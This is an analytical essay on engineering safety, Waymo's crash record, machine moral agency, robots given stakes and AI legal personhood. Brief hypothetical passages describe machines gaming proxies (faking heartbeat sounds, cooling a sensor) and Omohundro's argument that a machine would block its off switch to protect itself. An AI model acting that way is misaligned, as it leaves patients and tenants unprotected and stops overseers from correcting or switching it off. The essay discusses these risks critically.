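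The team then adds safety functions that work even if the main controls fail. If a lift car descends too fast, for instance, a mechanical governor triggers brakes that grip the guide rails. The governor needs no signal from the lift's controller, so it works even if the controller has a broken wire or a software error.

The international standard IEC 61508 sets targets for electrical and electronic safety functions at four safety integrity levels. Each level allows about a tenth as many dangerous failures as the level below. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to protect anybody.

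| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in frequent or constant use | Chance of failing when needed, for a function needed at most once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years.

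Suppose the team expects the boiler machine to try to light a chamber full of gas once every 20 years in any one building, and decides that an explosion once in 100,000 years is tolerable. It could add a gas detector that blocks the spark. To meet that target, the detector must fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which is level 3. The machine could be a learned system that nobody fully understands, because the detector limits the damage the machine can do.

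This calculation multiplies two probabilities, which is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the machine and the spark blocker both take their readings from the same detector, a dirty detector could disable both at once, and the explosion might happen within decades. The detector also protects only against the hazard the team thought of, not against others such as the child's drawing over the air vent.

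Engineers can estimate how often a valve or relay will fail from how quickly such parts wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in it causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so IEC 61508 mostly prescribes careful methods of writing and checking programs. These methods work poorly for a system that learned its behaviour from examples, because there is no complete specification to check it against. The 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in any function above level 1.

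### Driverless taxis against human drivers

A car has no equivalent of shutting the gas valve. Stopping is often safest, but not on a level crossing or in fast traffic, so no simple device can make a bad driver safe. The case for driverless taxis therefore depends much more on their driving record.

Waymo publishes the longest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with police records of crashes by human drivers, leaving out freeways and adjusting for the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human drivers' figure for injury crashes, because people fail to report about a third of them.

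On these figures, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have had. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, with about 3 against an expected 58. Because there were so few of these crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, if we treat the human figure as exact.

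Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash and by city. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65 per cent fewer in Los Angeles. Most of the difference between the cities comes from the human drivers, who had 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates were 0.67 and 0.86.

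These are a company's claims about its own product, although outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. The company's researchers have also published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of claims over about 25 million miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

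The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, a paper submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took a different approach to unreported crashes. Driverless car companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal government, while people often leave much worse crashes unreported. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent. Of these crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's driverless fleet covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, while human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same areas, again excluding freeways.

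| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
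| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

A ratio of 0.32 means 68 per cent fewer crashes. The confidence interval is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data. The overall result is clear, but for cyclists and pedestrians the intervals run from a large improvement to a worse rate than human drivers', so this study provides little evidence about either group. Waymo's own figures show 86 per cent fewer injury crashes with cyclists, over more than five times the distance.

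The two methods produce nearly the same result, with 81 per cent fewer injury crashes in the IIHS study and 82 per cent fewer in Waymo's. The IIHS figure excludes seven Waymo crashes with no recorded severity. Counting all seven as injury crashes would lower the reduction from 81 to about 72 per cent, which is still large.

The check is not fully independent. Teoh and colleagues took the mileage from Waymo and relied on descriptions that the companies had written and partly redacted. Teoh and Kidd had previously written guidelines for such studies with Waymo employees. The comparison also slightly favours the machines, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no occupants who could be injured. Waymo replies that crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, which can happen even when its own car is empty, are also down by 82 per cent.

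Both studies compare the cars with the general population of drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones, so they don't show that a Waymo car is safer than a sober, attentive driver. The average driver is a sensible comparison for someone deciding whether to allow the cars on the road, since that is mostly who the cars replace, but a passenger who already has a careful driver has less reason to switch.

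The studies also don't show that driverless cars in general are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo did. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies. Its results at intersections are consistent with Waymo's, but the mix doesn't show how often crashes happen. IIHS president David Harkey concludes in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

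### How much a clean record proves

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths. It says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference.

Suppose a machine has a probability *p* of killing someone on each trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that it gets through *N* of them without a death is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The largest *p* that still gives a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

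(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *N* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p* this means *p* ≈ 3/*N*. So after 3,000 boiler visits without an explosion, the landlord can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk per visit is below one in a thousand.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to driving. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is lower, a driverless fleet would have to drive *N* miles without a death, where *N* is about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If the fleet's death rate were 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, showing this would take about 11 billion miles.

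Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but its record includes a death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes crashes involving blameless drivers. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, which raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

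The answer also depends on which human rate one chooses. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, averaged over every kind of road. On the city streets in the IIHS study, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash for every 100 million miles. At that rate, only about 1.1 would be expected in the 50 million miles Waymo's cars covered, and human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. The fact that Waymo's cars had none is therefore weak evidence that they kill fewer people.

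Testing alone is an impractical way to verify the most reliable safety functions. A single device would have to run for 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, without a dangerous failure to show that it meets level 4 of IEC 61508, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁸ such failures per hour. The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in 1993 that if you know only that a program has run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is about one half. Engineers who claim a much higher chance need other evidence, such as an analysis of the design.

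Waymo supplements its record with simulations. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful, but they are no more reliable than the simulator that produced them.

### New conditions and new software

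A failure rate describes how a machine performs under the conditions in which it was tested. Suppose the boiler machine has made a million visits without a death, all to boilers that burn natural gas. The upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its risk is then about three deaths per million visits. The supplier then enters a rural market, where one boiler in a hundred burns propane. Natural gas rises, but propane is heavier than air and collects near the floor, where the machine never learned to test for it. If the machine kills someone on one in a thousand of its propane visits, that adds ten deaths per million visits in the rural market. The first million visits provided no evidence of this risk because none of them involved propane.

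The same limit applies to Waymo. Its comparisons cover cities with almost no snow and leave out freeways, where the company says its cars have driven only limited miles. Similarly, IEC 61508 allows engineers to cite a part's service history only if the earlier conditions of use resemble the new ones, and engineers must analyse any differences.

Defenders may point out that we license people on much less evidence, since a driving test lasts under an hour and usually includes no snow either. But an examiner can assume that someone who drives well for 40 minutes will recognise a child in a dinosaur costume as a child, because nearly all adults would. Nobody has this background knowledge about a new kind of machine, so an examiner would learn much less from the same test. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a machine has learned some causes if it has coped with a wide enough range of changes,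 but a long record in steady conditions doesn't guarantee this.

New software raises a similar problem. Waymo combines the miles from all its past versions because, it says, separating them would leave too few crashes for reliable statistics. That is reasonable for estimating the service's record so far, but a passenger rides with the latest version. Waymo's cars now cover about 50 million miles a quarter, so a new version would need more than 16 months without a death to meet the 275-million-mile standard. The company would probably have replaced it by then.

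Waymo tests each software version against set criteria before release and writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable. It uses the crash record to check that process rather than to justify a release. This is the best reply to the problem of versions, because a process can stay the same while the software changes. But each release then counts as one trial of the process, and there are far fewer releases than miles. If a company had made 60 releases and none had raised the crash rate, the next could still have as much as a 3/60, or 5 per cent, chance of raising it.

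Companies can limit the damage from a bad release by introducing new software in stages. The boiler supplier could first let the software make recommendations while a technician does the work. It could then let the machine work while she watches, and later alone in a few buildings. It would move to the next stage only if the results were good, and go back if they got worse.

How well this works depends on what the supplier counts. Suppose a new version has a fault that fills a flat with carbon monoxide after one visit in 2,000. The supplier has only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing this happen in the first 100 visits, and would need about 6,000 visits for a 95 per cent chance. But if the same fault also produces 20 slightly raised readings for every dangerous one, 300 visits are enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Monitoring therefore works best for faults that give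 small warnings before they do serious harm. A fault that leads straight to an explosion gives none, and good results for one hazard may be weak evidence about another. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers, but other vehicles ran into them only 40 per cent less often.

Staged release also makes the tenants in the first few buildings part of an experiment, and they may reasonably ask why it should be them. The supplier can reduce their risk by putting a carbon monoxide alarm in every flat, with its own sensor and battery. The alarm doesn't understand combustion either, but it would wake the tenants before the gas reached a deadly level, and their complaints would alert the supplier to the fault before anyone died.

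## The view that machines could be responsible agents or be given stakes

Most people in this dispute agree that the boiler machine has nothing to lose and can't answer for what it does, but they disagree about how much that matters. A smaller group thinks a machine could have something to lose or be responsible for its actions. Some hold that sophisticated machines already count as moral agents of a kind. Others want to build machines with needs of their own, or want the law to give machines money that a court could take away.

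### Agents without blame

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders made the best-known case that a machine can be a moral agent without having a mind. They set three conditions for agency: an agent changes its state in response to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does these things. The boiler's old controller meets the first condition when it loses the flame signal and shuts the valve, and the second if it has a timer. It fails the third because its rules never change. The new machine would meet all three if it learned from its visits.

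Whether something meets these conditions depends on which of its features an observer chooses to describe. A landlord who sees only the machine's visits would say that its rules change as it learns. An engineer reading its code might say that the learning procedure is itself a fixed rule, so the rules have not changed.

An agent is then morally good if all its actions respect a chosen threshold, and evil if any action violates it. For the boiler machine, the threshold might be a level of carbon monoxide in the flats. A machine that let the gas exceed that level even once would be evil, even if it had no free will, mental states or responsibility.

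This would let an investigator call a machine's action wrong without deciding whether the machine has a mind. But engineers already withdraw faulty relief valves without judging them morally, so it isn't clear what the moral label adds. Whether the label applies also depends on what someone has chosen to measure.

In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) explains that Floridi and Sanders call an agent "accountable" for a harm if it is the source of the harm, and "responsible" only if it also had the right intentions. She thinks nobody can separate moral agency from blame in this way, because calling something a moral agent already means that people can fairly praise or blame it. The disagreement is partly about the term "moral agent". If it means an agent that can grasp moral reasons, then Floridi and Sanders are describing a minimal agent whose actions can do good or harm.

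Véliz also worries that the people who designed, commissioned and audited a machine will take less care if others blame the machine instead of them. Participants in Kneer and Christen's experiment gave an AI pilot a good deal of the responsibility for a massacre, which suggests that she is right to worry. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, examines whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Himmelreich's point about whoever chose the machine applies here too, since a supplier that lets its machine rewrite its own safety checks can be asked to defend that choice.

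### Whether a moral agent has to feel

Véliz's main argument is about feeling, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A morally responsible agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A fact is a reason for an agent only if it matters to that agent.
3. Nothing matters to an agent that can't feel anything.
4. As far as anyone can tell, machines feel nothing.
5. So machines are not morally responsible.

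In Véliz's example, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. She says that the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no idea what aching arms feel like. She makes the same point with a "moral zombie", an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. If you ask it to get off your foot because it is hurting you, it will move. But it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it moves for the reason you gave. Unlike Haugeland, who asked for a commitment to getting things right, Véliz asks for the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

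She also predicts that machines will behave worse, because they pursue substitutes for what matters. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, since crying usually goes with suffering. He then has to add an exception for vaccinating children, and Véliz expects that he will always have missed another. This fairly describes a machine that follows written rules, but a machine that learns from examples doesn't work through a list of exceptions. Her claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons is also now a poor description of behaviour, because language models often revise a plan when someone points out a moral objection to it. Véliz can still argue that they only imitate a response to reasons.

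Her former doctoral student Jen Semler rejects step 3. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, goes through four abilities that a moral agent needs and argues that each could exist without any experience:

- **Acting intentionally.** People believe that Switzerland is a country, and act on the belief when they pack a passport, without the belief feeling like anything.
- **Having moral concepts.** An agent that had never felt pain could still know that people want pain to stop and that causing it is bad.
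- **Responding to moral reasons.** Suppose the quick way home would injure a bystander. A responsive agent notices this, counts it against the quick route and goes the long way. It would choose differently if the facts were different.
- **Understanding morality.** The agent can follow a moral explanation, put it in its own words and apply it to a similar case.

The last of these suggests a test for the boiler machine. If it understands why the heating should stay off when the flue may be leaking, it should be able to explain the reason to a cold tenant, and it should reach the same conclusion about a gas fire with a blocked chimney.

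Véliz and Semler disagree mostly about whether wanting something requires a feeling. Semler thinks a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action, and that a person can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything. Véliz could accept this about the marker but deny it about another person's pain. Watching machines won't settle the disagreement, because Véliz's zombie behaves exactly like a person who feels. For the same reason, the tenants couldn't use the answer to work out which of two equally well-behaved machines is safer, though they could use it to decide whether blaming a machine would be fair.

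Semler (2025) argues in the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* that existing language models and systems trained by trial and error don't qualify as responsible agents, because they lack the mental states that intentional action requires. Semler also argues that handing moral decisions to such systems is wrong even when their answers are accurate and reliable, because it replaces a moral action with mere behaviour. This partly explains the complaint that tenants lose something even when they are safer and fully compensated, since they lose a decision that someone made for moral reasons.

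How much this matters depends on which part of the visit the machine takes over. A minimal agent with a good enough record can light the burner. But on Semler's view, deciding about heating a newborn's flat in January requires a moral agent, so the machine would have to leave that decision to a technician.

### Machines and companies

The philosopher Christian List points out that we already hold some nonhuman agents responsible, namely companies. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents of this kind, and List thinks some machines qualify too.

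List uses the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppy practices throughout the ferry company, but the law did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. He thinks holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap.

List sees a similar responsibility gap with machines. Like Sparrow, he compares designers to the parents of grown-up children, because he thinks a machine with enough autonomy is an agent distinct from its designer. He argues that the people who design, own, operate and regulate it should answer for their own parts, but that these may add up to less responsibility than we would give a human who did the same thing. He would therefore allow autonomous machines in high-stakes work only if engineers make them function as moral agents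 or somebody has agreed to take on the liability.

The comparison with companies is weakest where the machine would have to make moral judgments. List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a responsible agent must be able to judge its options morally and have enough control to act on its judgment. A ferry company can do this because it has people in it. Its directors can discuss whether it is wrong to risk a ship sailing with its bow doors open, as the *Herald* did, and they can feel ashamed afterwards. A fine also costs the shareholders money, which gives them a reason to replace the directors. The boiler machine has no members who could do any of this, so someone could hold companies responsible but not machines.

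The ferry case seems to me a better argument for holding the supplier responsible than the machine. The supplier is a company too, and a court can find its procedures sloppy without treating the machine as a moral agent. But if the supplier was careful throughout and the machine still killed someone, calling the machine responsible would give the family a culprit, though probably not a meaningful apology.

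*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects to both of his conditions. It argues that requiring machines to be moral is too demanding when there are other ways to check their quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability fills a responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. For example, an insurer that agrees to pay for a death isn't to blame for it just because it agreed to pay.

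### Robots with needs of their own

In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed a different remedy, which was to build robots that have to look after their own bodies. Living things survive by homeostasis, keeping conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the limits their bodies can stand. Engineers usually try to make robots tougher, but Man and Damasio wanted to begin by "introducing vulnerability" (quoted in Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte, 2022, *Mind the matter*). Their robots would have soft bodies that a sharp edge or a hot pipe could damage. Sensors throughout the body would detect the damage, and the robot would learn to avoid it.

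One way to build this uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a numerical reward. Normally an engineer decides what earns a reward, such as finishing a job. In a version that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published in 2014, the reward comes from the agent's own condition. Suppose a robot works best with its battery at 80 per cent and its gripper at 30 °C. If we count one percentage point of charge and one degree as equally important, its distance from its ideal condition is

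*D* = √((80 − charge)² + (30 − temperature)²)

and the reward for an action is *D* before the action minus *D* after it.

With the battery at 50 per cent and the gripper at 30 °C, *D* is 30. Recharging to 80 per cent brings *D* down to 0 and earns a reward of 30. If the robot instead grips a hot valve and the gripper reaches 70 °C, *D* rises to √(30² + 40²) = 50, so the reward is −20. When the gripper cools, the robot gets the 20 back, and the burn would have no effect on its total reward if both counted equally. The method therefore gives later rewards less weight, so a burn lowers the total even if the damage is temporary.

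This formula has no term for the tenants. Like the technician's fear for her own body, it would guard against an explosion but not against carbon monoxide in the flats. An engineer could add a term for the air upstairs, and that might work well, but it would be an ordinary goal that somebody had chosen for the robot.

Researchers have since built parts of what Man and Damasio proposed. In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested a program that classified pictures of handwritten digits and clothes, and whose classifications affected its own ability to learn. They described this as giving the program "skin in the game". When they kept changing which labels went with which pictures, the vulnerable program adapted better than an ordinary one, with the greatest advantage when the labels changed fastest. However, the experiment only involved sorting pictures, which is very different from physical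 work such as handling gas.

In the same year, engineers at Cornell University demonstrated a soft four-legged robot that could detect a puncture in its leg, heal it in about a minute and change how it walked. Other researchers have built tiny swimming machines from frog cells. These machines are alive and can close their own wounds, but they live on food stored in their cells and die when it runs out. None of these projects combines a body at risk with a job that could hurt somebody.

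### Whether a regulated variable is a stake

A thermostat regulates a room's temperature, and nobody thinks it has anything to lose. Man and Damasio's robot regulates its own condition and would break down if it failed to. According to Harrison and colleagues, Tom Froese holds that this precariousness is the original reason things matter to a living being, an idea close to Jonas's. But a robot with a flat battery is not dead, since someone can recharge it years later. For the risk to be comparable, engineers might have to make the robot lose everything it had learned if it let itself break down, which would give it a motive to be reliable but also make it less reliable.

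In *Who cares about a computation?* (2026), the mathematician David Spivak says that a machine can keep track of a condition without caring about it. He imagines a computer that looks after a patient and counts a detected heartbeat as success. It could succeed by installing a device that makes heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. Someone who cared would realise that the sound no longer meant anything and rush to the patient. Spivak says that a machine cares about something only if it is bothered when that thing declines, and if fixing it is the easiest way to stop being bothered. He expects that someone will eventually build such a machine, but he doesn't know how to specify the part about being bothered.

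The robot with the hot gripper fails Spivak's test if it can raise its reward by cooling the temperature sensor while the rest of the gripper burns. Engineers can make this difficult, for example by using many sensors. Evolution did something similar when it made hunger hard to ignore.

Whether a stake also requires feeling depends on what the stake is for. A stake meant to make the machine careful doesn't require feeling, because a variable that reliably changes the machine's behaviour is enough. But an engineer can often get the same care more directly by rewarding safe work. Feeling matters much more if the stake is meant to let people punish the machine. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* argues that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. If the stake is meant to make the tenants' deaths matter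 to whoever lights the burner, nobody has explained how they could matter to something that feels nothing.

Man and Damasio hoped that feeling would follow from regulation. *Artificial consciousness* (Chella, 2023) explains that moving away from the stable state would act like a bad feeling and moving back towards it like a good one. A robot with something like feelings might then feel empathy for people. Chella also describes Minoru Asada's design, which gives a robot a model of the nervous system's response to pain and lets it pick up the distress of others. But having feelings doesn't guarantee empathy. Psychopaths can suffer and can understand quite well what others feel, yet they share little of their distress.

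### When the machine's needs conflict with the job

A robot that has learned to protect its body has the same reason as a technician to stay out of a room full of gas, so giving it a stake removes one of the clearest advantages of using a machine.

The engineer could add a reward for protecting the tenants that outweighs a burnt gripper. If the reward is 100, the robot will accept damage worth up to 100 and abandon the tenants when the damage would be worse. If the engineer instead makes the tenants' safety outweigh any damage, the robot will always go in. But then its own needs don't affect the decision, so its stake contributes nothing in the emergency people most wanted it for.

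The emergency stop creates a similar difficulty, because a robot that counts being switched off as a loss can gain by keeping people away from the switch. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a machine without bodily needs would tend to protect itself, because it can't achieve its goal if someone destroys it. Véliz objects to his calling this a "drive", since the machine feels no pull towards anything. She may be right, but a machine that blocks the switch is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. Giving a machine needs of its own still makes a practical difference, because it then has a reason to survive even at the expense of its work. A machine that protects itself only to finish its work has no such reason.

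### The case for a moratorium

If the project succeeded and the robot could suffer, people might owe it protection. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because a conscious machine might suffer. On his account, a being suffers if it is conscious, has a sense of itself, has states that are bad for it, and can't step back from those states because it experiences them as real and its own. We don't know how to tell when a machine meets these conditions, and because software is easy to copy, a supplier might make thousands of suffering machines by mistake.

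Man and Damasio's project is a natural target for such a ban, since they explicitly wanted to design machines with something like feelings. What else the ban would cover is less clear, because researchers disagree about what produces consciousness and so about which experiments risk it. Chella cites a 2023 review of the leading theories, which concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate. In April of that year, the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science called in an open letter for more consciousness research to accompany work on AI. Such research is compatible with a ban on building conscious machines, and the ban would probably be hard to apply without it.

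Chella also reports discussions of whether a machine could be conscious without suffering, perhaps in a calm state like those Buddhist meditators describe. That would remove much of the moral problem. But a machine that stayed completely calm as it was destroyed would also lack the fear of loss that was supposed to make it careful, although it might still have pleasant experiences to lose.

List thinks a conscious machine might have a claim to stronger moral status, but he calls the possibility very hypothetical. If a machine did have that status, the landlord could no longer send it into a room full of gas just to avoid risking a technician. He would have to consider what he owed the machine, and he would lose much of his reason for buying it.

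### Electronic persons

A legislature could give a machine something to lose without giving it feelings. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. Its resolution also suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a registration number linking each robot to its fund.

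Under such a scheme, the family of a poisoned tenant could sue the boiler machine, and a court could award them compensation from the machine's assets. But insurance and a compensation fund can pay the family even if the machine is not a legal person, as car insurance does after a crash. Personhood adds a new defendant, but it is unclear whether anyone needs one.

In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea, which they said was based on an overestimate of what robots could do. The Commission didn't take up the idea. By October 2020, Parliament itself said that any reform should start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

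In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto have since made a more careful case. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies give to things to solve practical problems. On this view, we can decide which parts of the bundle would be useful without first finding out what a machine really is. They suggest, for example, "sanctionability without suffrage", under which a court could penalise a machine that had no right to vote.

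Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. They can do this without deciding that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. If the system harms someone, there may be no person to sue, but a court could seize its money or stop its software.

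This is a good argument for machines without owners, but the boiler machine has a landlord and a supplier, both of whom are easy to find. Arresting a ship also puts pressure on the people who want it back. Seizing an ownerless machine's money could compensate the family, but it would not put pressure on anyone.

They also discuss the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor, and the law recognises that people have duties towards it. A community might one day feel the same about an AI system that had taught its children for generations. But this kind of personhood protects the river, and the tenants need protection themselves.

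Joanna Bryson, who thinks we should rely on machines without trusting them, is the best-known opponent of making them legal persons. According to Chella, she accepts that it might be possible to build a machine that acts as a moral agent, but thinks doing so is neither necessary nor desirable. In a 2017 paper with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, she argued that people would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. A boiler supplier could register each machine as a separate person, give it a small fund and keep the profits. If a machine killed someone, the family could take any money left in its fund but might get nothing from the supplier.

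Something like this has happened without machines. The International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. The English courts held that the council was separate from its members, so the creditors couldn't make the governments pay.

Leibo and colleagues can reply that a legislature could let people sue the machine without releasing its owner, since the parts of the bundle can be assigned separately. People with a claim against a ship, for example, can often pursue its owner too. This answers much of Bryson's objection, but it leaves much less reason to sue the machine when its owner is available. The proposal is then most useful for machines whose owners nobody can find, and a legislature might prefer to ban those from dangerous work.

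Some American states have ruled out machine personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. All three laws also deny personhood to parts of the natural world, so under them none of these states could make a river a legal person, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and preventing them from owning property, managing companies or marrying.

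Companies remain legal persons under these laws, which may offer a way round them. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, write its operating agreement so that software makes all the decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that this would work, partly because many states dissolve a company once its last member leaves. If it did work, the family could have to sue a company that has no human members.

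## Whether people with more to lose do safer work

Giving a machine money that a court could seize, or a body it has to protect, makes the tenants safer only if having something to lose makes a worker more careful. Nobody can yet test this on a machine that relights boilers, but researchers have tested it on people for decades. In the best experiment, researchers would choose at random which of several thousand technicians could lose their licences for a mistake, then compare the number of poisonings in the two groups. Nobody has done anything like this in a dangerous trade, so researchers instead look at what happened when a law, a wage or an insurance premium changed.

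### Doctors and the threat of a lawsuit

American doctors are the best-studied group, because states have changed their rules on lawsuits at different times. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared doctors' legal risk with how well their patients did. The studies used measures of legal risk such as insurance premiums, past claims or state limits on damages.

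| Outcome | Studies | No association with legal risk | Some or limited evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births (such as injuries to the baby) | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. The studies were too different to combine into a single estimate, and a study can find no association because it was too small to detect one. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), argues that grouping subtle legal changes with measures such as premiums may have hidden a real effect. It adds that doctors often misjudge their legal risk and won't take more care in response to a threat they don't know about.

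Many later studies examine caps on damages for pain and suffering, which reduce how much an insurer may have to pay when a doctor is careless. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 findings on caps and similar reforms. They conclude that caps usually lower doctors' legal risk and lead them to give less treatment, but do not generally make patients worse off. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and a hospital association funded it.

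*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) is one exception. It found more preventable injuries in hospitals after states capped malpractice damages. An earlier version, which the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed for the online journal Jotwell, compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not, and found an increase of 10 to 15 per cent. The increase was gradual and did not show up in deaths, so studies that counted deaths soon after a cap could have missed it. But the injury figures came from billing records, and something else may have changed in those five states.

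Births are another exception, and they provide some of the best evidence for the stakes view. Under joint and several liability, a family can collect its whole award from any one defendant, so a hospital may have to pay a careless doctor's share. Many states have limited this rule. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six findings that births went better after these limits, three that the limits had no effect, and none that births went worse. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found fewer complications after these limits and more after caps on damages. They argued that doctors take more care when they have to pay their own share.

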